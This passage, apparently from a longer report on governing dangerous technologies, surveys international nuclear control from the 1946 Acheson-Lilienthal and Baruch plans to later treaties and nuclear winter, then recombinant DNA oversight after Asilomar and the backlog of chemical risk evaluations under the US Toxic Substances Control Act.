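International ownership also changed what counted as a violation. Under an ordinary ban, a government with a uranium mine could say that the ore was for power stations, and the accuser would have to prove otherwise. Under the board's plan, it would be illegal for anyone but the Authority to open a uranium mine, a reactor or a separation plant. Opening one would be, in the words of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "a 'red light' without more". A secret programme would need many such installations, so other countries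 would have several chances to notice it before a bomb existed.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The board therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The plan offered early warning and a rough balance afterwards, but no guarantee that a determined state could never build a bomb.

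### Learning of new dangers first

The plan came closest to process-level oversight in proposing that the Authority do weapons research itself. The board reasoned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as knowledge grew. If some other material turned out to be usable in a bomb, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called for the Authority "to be the first to know", so that it could extend the safeguards to cover it. The board also warned that no law of nature required separation plants to be as large, or to use as much power, as those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. An agency that only policed existing designs might not recognise a smaller plant.

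In terms of the two models, the board tried to tie protection to the growth of technology. The Authority would have learned more as the field advanced, because its own scientists would have done much of the research.

But the board did not share Tanny's wish to restrain the growth of knowledge. It thought attempts to suppress inquiry were doomed and led to inquisitions, and it hoped to use curiosity to attract recruits. The plan would have restricted materials, plants and research on explosives, and left all other research open to everyone.

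Giving one body a monopoly on bomb research would have required member states to trust it with extremely dangerous knowledge. The Authority's right to do this research became one of the sticking points in the United Nations talks, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. A Soviet counterproposal in 1947 would have let an international commission do research on peaceful uses only.

### How the technical assumptions fared

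The licensed power stations depended on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The added isotope would spoil the fuel as an explosive but leave it usable in a reactor. Isotopes of one element are chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. The board acknowledged that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort, and that cleverer bomb designs might make denatured material usable in weapons. It estimated that a government that diverted one power station's fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

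Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, as did General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a highly speculative fix that history has not borne out. That verdict is fairer for plutonium than for uranium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotopes that were supposed to make it unusable in bombs. Uranium diluted with its heavier isotope is still useless for bombs until someone enriches it, and most nuclear power stations now run on such fuel. But gas centrifuges have made enrichment plants far smaller than those at Oak Ridge, and they use far less power, much as the board feared.

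The failure damaged the plan because denaturing was supposed to keep the Authority small. The board expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and half from licensed ones. Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to own nearly the whole industry or rely on the kind of inspection the board had rejected.

Uranium also proved more abundant than planners had hoped. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s there was too much of it for control of the mines to work. An unauthorised mine would still have been a clear violation, but the Authority would have had to watch far more territory to find one.

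The board's record on fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun, is more mixed. Its public text said that people could not maintain such reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, in November 1952. This would not have defeated the board's system, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary fission bomb to set it off, so whoever controlled uranium would have controlled both. The board had looked for facts that would stay true as the technology changed, and the role of uranium was one of them.

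### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he kept the Authority, its control of dangerous plants and its monopoly on explosives research. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

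Historians differ on how much else Baruch changed. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's information office, counts enforcement as the one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe add a larger role for private companies in mining and refining, and an opening survey of Soviet uranium that would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The idea for the survey largely came from the consultants, who had already made raw materials the Authority's first task and had left open how long the United States would go on making bombs in the meantime.

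Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have had to disarm with no means of checking on anyone else.

The dispute over the veto took up much of the talks but mattered little in practice. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch was unwilling to compromise, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes his view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

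Technical experts made more progress than the diplomats. In the autumn of 1946 the commission's scientific committee reported that it saw no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, though its Soviet member called the information incomplete. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks dragged on until the General Assembly suspended them in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

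### Could the plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each probably enough on their own. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed Soviet weaknesses and the locations of Soviet military sites, which secrecy protected from American bombers. The order of steps raised the same difficulty, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be vulnerable if the other withdrew.

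Neither government was deeply committed either. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army, and underestimated how soon they would lose their monopoly. The U.S. Congress study reports that two of the government's senior science advisers expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years, while Groves thought twenty more likely. The Soviet Union took four years. American secrecy also confused the Americans themselves, and one military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

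In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he followed the negotiations closely, but concludes that this does not mean he thought agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who took part in the talks, was less sure that they had been bound to fail. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, he points to a Soviet offer of 11 June 1947 that would have created an international commission with its own inspectors, regular access to mines and plants in every country, and special investigations where members suspected a violation. He wrote to colleagues at the time that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.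 Even so, he helped draft the statement justifying the Western majority's rejection of the offer in April 1948. He later wondered whether they had missed a unique chance because they were too attached to international ownership to consider a weaker scheme.

The offer was seriously flawed because the ban on weapons had to take effect before inspections began. Goldschmidt also accepted that Moscow may have made the offer only because it expected a refusal. He imagined an early treaty that left two nuclear powers with small arsenals, and did not think either would have renounced the bomb. That is compatible with Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, which concerns full international control. They also warn that this was a single episode, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, for example if Stalin had died in 1945.

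Whatever the plan's chances were, they became worse with time. Goldschmidt argued that the United States could not have hidden a significant number of bombs in mid-1946, when only half a dozen existed. Once each side had thousands, no inspector could confirm that a government had declared them all. Collingridge's dilemma predicts this kind of entrenchment, although here people had understood the main danger from the start.

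### The treaties that governments did agree

A series of separate agreements, each with its own purpose, replaced the plan. The first binding international rules came in February 1947, when peace treaties forbade Italy, Finland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria to possess atomic weapons. By the strict definition, the control lag was therefore under three years from Bohr's memorandum, but none of those countries had a bomb. The first treaty that seriously constrained countries with nuclear weapons came in 1963, nineteen years after the memorandum, and the first limits on the two largest arsenals came in 1972.

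| Agreed | Measure | What it required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspection of civil nuclear material under agreements with states | Operating |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No new nuclear states; talks on disarmament | In force, but its last three review conferences failed |
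| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Caps on long-range missile launchers; limits on missile defences | Ended |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Destruction of a whole class of land-based missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Large cuts in long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Never entered into force |
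| 2010 | New START | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each for the United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest successor to the Authority. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal, which offered other countries civil nuclear technology in return for promises not to make weapons. The Agency checks that countries do not divert declared material, but it owns no mines or fuel factories and cannot close a plant. It can report violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

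Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounce them and accept the Agency's inspections. Goldschmidt noted the irony that, by February 1986, 127 countries had renounced the bomb without assurance that all others would be prevented from making one. In 1948, he and his colleagues had called it completely unrealistic to expect any country to do this.

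Even so, the board's objections to inspection were often right. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the explosion peaceful. Under the 1946 plan, national ownership of such a reactor would itself have been a violation. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The Agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

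Limits on arsenals came late and have mostly lapsed. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The Federation of American Scientists puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. By January 2026 the total was about 12,000, more than four-fifths below the peak and close to the level of the late 1950s. Treaties explain only part of this decline. The Cold War also ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1991 both sides withdrew thousands of short-range weapons under parallel pledges made outside any treaty.

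The decline has since slowed, and much of it now comes from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 left the two largest arsenals without any treaty limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that spring ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The treaty remains in force, so members without nuclear weapons are still bound not to acquire them, but the failure showed how little the members now agree about disarmament, the other half of the treaty's bargain.

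### An effect that nobody noticed for almost forty years

While diplomats negotiated limits on missiles, scientists had overlooked what may be the deadliest effect of a nuclear war. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to darken much of the Northern Hemisphere. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the consequences and named them *nuclear winter*. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds, where nothing washes it out quickly, and block enough sunlight to chill the continents and ruin harvests. Most of the victims could live in countries that no bomb had hit.

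The public had known since 1945 how powerful the bomb was and that it set cities on fire. A major American scientific review in 1975 had examined dust and damage to the ozone layer but not smoke. The people who made the connection mostly came from outside the weapons laboratories. Crutzen worked on the chemistry of the ozone layer, and members of Sagan's group had studied dust storms on Mars. This is strong evidence for the value of cross-cutting expertise, since the missing knowledge already existed in a neighbouring field.

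The Authority proposed in 1946 probably would not have found the effect sooner. Its research was to cover new materials, reactors and explosives, the areas where its planners expected surprises. It could have led the world in bomb physics without studying how burning cities affect the climate.

The size of the effect is still in dispute. Some models in the later 1980s produced a milder "nuclear autumn", while newer ones found cooling that would last for years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. A group at Los Alamos had earlier calculated that a regional war would send much less soot to high altitude. The size of the effect depends on how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody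 can test at full scale.

If the more severe estimates are right, the number of warheads is a poor measure of the remaining danger. Two countries with a few hundred weapons between them could cause a global famine, so a fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 would reduce the worst possible outcome by much less than four-fifths. No arms treaty directly addresses nuclear winter, for instance by restricting the targeting of cities. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that studies of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, so they had some influence on policy if his recollection is accurate.

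### What the long peace can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The board of 1946 had called the chances of safety "hopeless" if nations kept dangerous activities in their own hands. Specialised management, with no authority over the whole process, has therefore done far better than the board expected.

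It is harder to establish how much the treaties contributed to this success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let governments renounce the bomb while checking on their neighbours, and inspections made cheating riskier. But many countries that could have built nuclear weapons also had American protection. Fear of retaliation and a growing sense that using nuclear weapons would be monstrous restrained the countries that had them. Luck also helped. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on thin evidence that it was a false alarm.

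The absence of nuclear war is also limited evidence about the yearly risk. Seventy-seven years have passed since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3% in each of those years, the world would have had only about a 10% chance of avoiding one, so a risk that high looks unlikely. The chance of avoiding war would have been 46% at a yearly risk of 1% and 93% at 0.1%, so the record favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. The difference matters for the future, because at 1% a year the world would have only a 37% chance of getting through another century without nuclear war.

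## Recombinant DNA: a research pause and one committee for a whole technique

Unlike the planners of 1946, who never got their Atomic Development Authority, American biologists in the 1970s got a body that oversaw an entire research technique, regardless of the organism or purpose. Scientists themselves asked for it, after agreeing to stop some of their own experiments.

### Joining DNA from different species

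Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. By the early 1970s, they could cut DNA at precise points with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher could therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copied the foreign gene every time it divided. Companies later used this method to make human insulin.

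The danger came partly from the choice of bacterium. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If an engineered strain escaped, it might spread genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause cancer.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to face this worry. In 1971 his group planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with other DNA and eventually put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned that June to object. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the data available at the time on several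 million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, though nobody had yet done a thorough study.

### Two letters and a seven-month pause

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco told a conference in New Hampshire that the enzyme EcoRI could be used to splice DNA from different sources. The scientists present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who had chaired the conference, wrote that new kinds of virus "with biological activity of unpredictable nature may eventually be created", and asked for a committee to study the problem.

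The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), was published that July with eleven signatures and went much further than the first letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

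The letter acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. The signatories included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had together done the plasmid experiments that prompted the first letter. The pause had no legal force and lasted about seven months.

### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 21 journalists. The organisers mainly invited people who did recombinant DNA research, planned to do it or knew about its hazards.

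The participants could not measure the risks, and the experiments needed to measure them were often the same ones suspected of being dangerous. Some virologists thought existing precautions for tumour viruses were nearly enough. The working group on plasmids wanted many new restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the pause without new restrictions.

A compromise became possible because biological safeguards could supplement walls and air filters. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who had expected to be barred from their experiments could now work on making them safer, and some spent an evening at the conference designing a less hazardous virus for carrying genes.

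The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), said that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set out four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

| Estimated risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
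| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the organism more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

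Some experiments were to wait altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of engineered organisms that could make harmful products. Standards for all other experiments would be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. This is close to what Collingridge later called a corrigible decision, because the participants expected to be wrong and made the rules easy to correct.

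On the last morning, Berg asked for a show of hands on the provisional statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording.

### From a conference statement to a condition of funding

NIH had already created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after Asilomar ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Detailed guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and, according to NIH (1976), were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

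The 1973 letter is the best starting point for measuring the control lag, because it set out reasoning that other scientists could check. The interim rules followed 19 months after the letter, and the full guidelines 35 months after it. Counting from Pollack's private call in 1971 would add about two years. Even then, the lag was short compared with the 19 years it took to constrain the nuclear powers by treaty.

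However, the comparison makes the biologists look better than they should, because their rules covered fewer people. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Johnson (1982) explains that the first version bound only research supported by NIH. Other federal agencies soon applied it to the work they funded, and most companies followed it voluntarily. The RAC advised and the NIH director decided, but together they could keep a funded laboratory from doing an experiment, because a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding.

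Congress considered laws that would bind everyone doing recombinant DNA research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, all of which failed. One proposal would have stopped all the research until its risks had been assessed, and others would have licensed laboratories. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines because officials could revise them more easily than laws. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it funded.

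Some cities made their own rules. Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who asked why it belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities. In 1976 the city council declared a three-month moratorium and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board accepted the research but asked for more safeguards than NIH did.

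These local rules mattered more than they first seemed to. Commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use, as Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, and private firms without federal grants had to follow city rules but not the federal guidelines. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a Cambridge company, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the firm was asking the city for permission to grow bacteria on a much larger scale. The company's president then took samples from the sewers. Scheffler found that firms came to value local regulation because it made public opposition more predictable, and ninety communities around Boston had adopted rules by 2024.

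### How the rules relaxed

The guidelines stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978. By then researchers had good reasons to think the most common experiments were safe. The usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, had lived in culture since the 1920s and did poorly in the human gut. In 1977 specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn it into a dangerous pathogen by accident. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by putting the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected.

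NIH then relaxed the rules in steps:

- December 1978: it revised the guidelines and added a procedure for changing them again, with public notice and open meetings. The RAC gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists.
- January 1980: it lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used.
- July 1981: it exempted most K-12 work from the guidelines.
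- April 1982: it simplified the rules further but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The RAC had considered making the whole system voluntary and decided against it by 17 votes to 3.

This was a rare case of regulators removing restrictions as systematically as they had imposed them, but it still took time. Johnson says people recognised by 1978 that the rules researchers worked under were unnecessarily restrictive. A shortage of high-containment laboratories also delayed some experiments that later proved harmless.

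### Dividing biotechnology by product

By the early 1980s, companies wanted to sell engineered drugs and to release engineered organisms outdoors, although the 1976 guidelines had barred such releases. The committee advised a research funder, so it could not license medicines or pesticides. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded in June 1986 with the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, which assigned biotechnology to existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration took drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture took crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and certain other microbes.

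The reasoning was that a product's danger depends on what it does, regardless of how it is made. Insulin from bacteria should meet the same standards as insulin from pigs, and drug specialists are the right people to check it. The change also brought legal powers over companies, which NIH had lacked.

The new arrangement fitted some cases badly. In *Regulating Science*, Fogleman (1987) pointed out that Congress had written the relevant laws for finished products, and agencies now had to apply them to research. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, stated in *Biotechnology* (1986) that existing rules already protected employees. But an organism that met no law's definition could escape review. In 2011, for example, the Department of Agriculture decided that its plant-pest rules did not cover a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because the developer had used no material from a plant pest.

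The committee meant to look for such gaps was weak. An earlier proposal had included a board with power to supervise and review the agencies' work, but Hoffmann (1989) explains that the committee the government created could only advise and coordinate. By 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency had announced that it would stop attending until the committee was reformed. The framework had therefore replaced one committee for a whole technique with several strong specialist agencies and a committee that could not supervise them.

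### What became of the advisory committee

The RAC took on the review of gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into patients. It reviewed its first gene therapy trial in 1989, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had authority over these trials, so the two reviews increasingly overlapped. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to send the RAC only selected cases, and the following year NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) announced a plan to abolish the committee.

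The committee survived, and the death of a patient, Jesse Gelsinger, in a 1999 trial brought renewed scrutiny. But as gene therapy became more familiar, the case for a second review weakened again. From 2016 the RAC reviewed only exceptional trials. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews, closed a national database of gene-transfer studies and renamed the committee. NIH (2019) explained that the renamed committee would advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. It no longer had a part in approving particular experiments.

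### Good control or a small hazard?

Asilomar is known as the model of responsible science. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call the system that followed a "remarkable success story", but accept that the original fears were greatly overstated. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident.

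That record alone can't show whether the precautions worked, since either good containment or a harmless technique would explain the absence of accidents. The years after NIH exempted most K-12 work from the rules in 1981 are more informative. If containment had been preventing disasters, accidents should have become more common. They did not, so the hazard was probably small all along for the great majority of experiments.

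That reasoning doesn't apply to the experiments that stayed under tight control, such as those with dangerous pathogens. The precautions may have mattered a great deal in those experiments, and later disputes over pathogen research concern the same kind of work.

Fredrickson argued that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore both the absence of accidents and the later benefits, because nobody knew of either in 1975. By that standard the pause looks sensible. Seven months was a modest delay for finding out whether the worst fears were plausible, and the containment rules gave researchers a reason to develop safer organisms. In terms of the earlier models, the pause delayed the technology so that protection could catch up.

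But conditions were unusually favourable. The technique was new, and no large industry yet depended on it. The leading practitioners could fit into one conference hall, and many of them relied on a single funder. Parson's category of risks from research itself fits this situation well. Tanny's proposal to restrain knowledge in general would have none of these advantages.

The organisers also made agreement easier by keeping the agenda narrow. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), observed that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had told the conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

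The most serious omission was weapons. Rules about laboratory accidents could not stop a government that wanted to make a pathogen more dangerous. In June 1982 the RAC declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. But the convention had no system of verification. Defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, was at the time secretly running a large weapons programme that included genetic engineering.

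### The return to Asilomar in 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. Their agenda included much of what the first meeting had left out. They split into groups on pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), engineered organisms used outside containment, and the future of biotechnology.

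The 2025 anniversary meeting produced no single set of rules. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the one consensus statement of 1975 with the 27 "entreaties", or appeals, from 2025. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the organisers published an entreaty only if at least 30 participants were named as its authors or endorsers. Support from about a tenth of those present was therefore enough, so publication is weak evidence of what participants as a whole believed.

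Critics questioned whether even a consensus would have carried much weight. Civil society groups and academics released an open statement during the meeting, disputing the meeting's democratic legitimacy and arguing that scientists should not regulate themselves (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). The first conference had faced the same complaint, but the RAC turned its conclusions into interim rules within a day. By 2025 the RAC's reviews had ended, and the new meeting's entreaties were not binding.

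## Industrial chemicals: assessing hazards one substance at a time

Industrial chemicals allow a more direct test of the warehouse analogy than biotechnology does, because regulators publish how many substances are on the market and how many they have assessed. In the United States, more than 42,000 substances in current use have never had a full evaluation under the main chemicals law. Most of this backlog comes from a decision Congress made in 1976 rather than from new substances.

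### The law of 1976 and the failed asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers industrial and household chemicals, but not drugs, food additives or pesticides, which have their own laws. About 62,000 substances already in commerce stayed on the market without review. A company that wanted to make a new substance had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days beforehand, but didn't have to test the substance. Before restricting a chemical, EPA had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" remedy. EPA could order companies to run tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which was hard to show without tests.

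Asbestos proved hard to regulate even though evidence of its harm came early. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, and Britain introduced the first dust regulations 33 years later, in 1931. In the United States, EPA ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products in 1989, after a decade of work. Companies sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule. The court held that EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail and had not properly weighed the dangers of the substitutes, though it did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous.

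EPA rarely tried again. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026) counts only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the law's first forty years. That rule, issued in 1978, covered PCBs, a group of oily liquids used in electrical equipment. Congress had singled them out in the act. A more common count is five chemicals, including asbestos and certain propellants banned from aerosol cans.

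### Counting the backlog

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" test. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and must restrict the chemical if it does.

EPA's list of chemicals in American commerce contained 86,862 substances in August 2025, 42,578 of them in active use (EPA, *Now Available*, 2025). EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, updated on 22 October 2026, shows 22 chemicals with final evaluations, ten with drafts and six at earlier stages. Of the 22, EPA had issued final rules restricting asbestos and four solvents. It had used other provisions for a few more chemicals, including five long-lasting ones that it restricted in January 2021 without full evaluations.

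The 22 evaluations cover about one active substance in 1,900. The time needed for the rest depends on the assumed pace.

| Pace of full evaluations | Evaluations per year | Years to finish the other 42,556 |
|---|---|---|
| Average since the reform of June 2016 | 2.1 | About 20,000 |
| Average since EPA finished the first one in June 2020 | 3.5 | About 12,000 |
| Legal minimum: twenty under way at once, three years each | 6.7 | About 6,400 |
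| Best year so far (2020) | 9 | About 4,700 |

Even if EPA complied perfectly with the law, evaluating every substance would therefore take more than six thousand years. Congress never meant the agency to evaluate them all in such depth, since the law lets it set aside substances that look harmless. But EPA had set aside only twenty by early 2020. Companies make or import fewer than 9,000 substances in large quantities, but evaluating even these would take nearly a thousand years at the best pace so far.

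EPA has not kept to the legal minimum either. It gave twenty chemicals high priority in December 2019 but finished none of the evaluations within the three and a half years the law allows. Ten were still unfinished in October 2026. The consulting firm Acta wrote in the National Law Review that it expected EPA to complete many more evaluations before February 2027 under a court-ordered agreement. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, attributes missed deadlines partly to EPA's difficulty recruiting staff. The delays have also let states regulate chemicals themselves. EPA missed a deadline for overriding state rules on more than a dozen chemicals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026).

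### Old substances and new arrivals

The American list has grown more slowly in recent years, unlike the pile in Tanny's warehouse, which grows because packages arrive ever faster. According to EPA's *Now Available* (2021), the list contained 86,607 substances in August 2021. It had gained 255 in four years, or about 64 a year, compared with an average of more than 500 a year since the late 1970s. The recent figure may understate how many new substances are being invented, because some new polymers are exempt from listing and slow reviews keep other substances off the market. Still, about 70% of the substances on the list have been there since the start.

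Since 2016, EPA has had to make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before anyone may manufacture it, as GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains. So although the agency finished only five full evaluations in those four years, it did not add 250 unexamined chemicals to the backlog. The new-chemical reviews also run late. GAO found that EPA typically met the deadline for them less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*, from the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, predicted that EPA would continue to have trouble reducing the backlog of pending notices.

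When EPA is late reviewing a new chemical, the manufacturer has to wait, which may keep a safer product off the market, but a late review of an existing chemical leaves people exposed to it in the meantime. The approval requirement works like the rule in the earlier model that holds a technology back until protection is ready. Congress applied it to new substances and left existing ones to EPA, whose minimum workload does not depend on how many there are.

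### One use at a time

EPA may have to reconsider a chemical even after it finishes an evaluation. Methylene chloride is a solvent and paint stripper whose fumes have killed dozens of workers in enclosed spaces. EPA selected it for evaluation in December 2016, published the evaluation in June 2020 and issued a rule in 2024. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the court that had overturned the asbestos ban, struck down the rule. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the court also struck down the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. EPA now has to reconsider both, nearly ten years after it selected the chemical.

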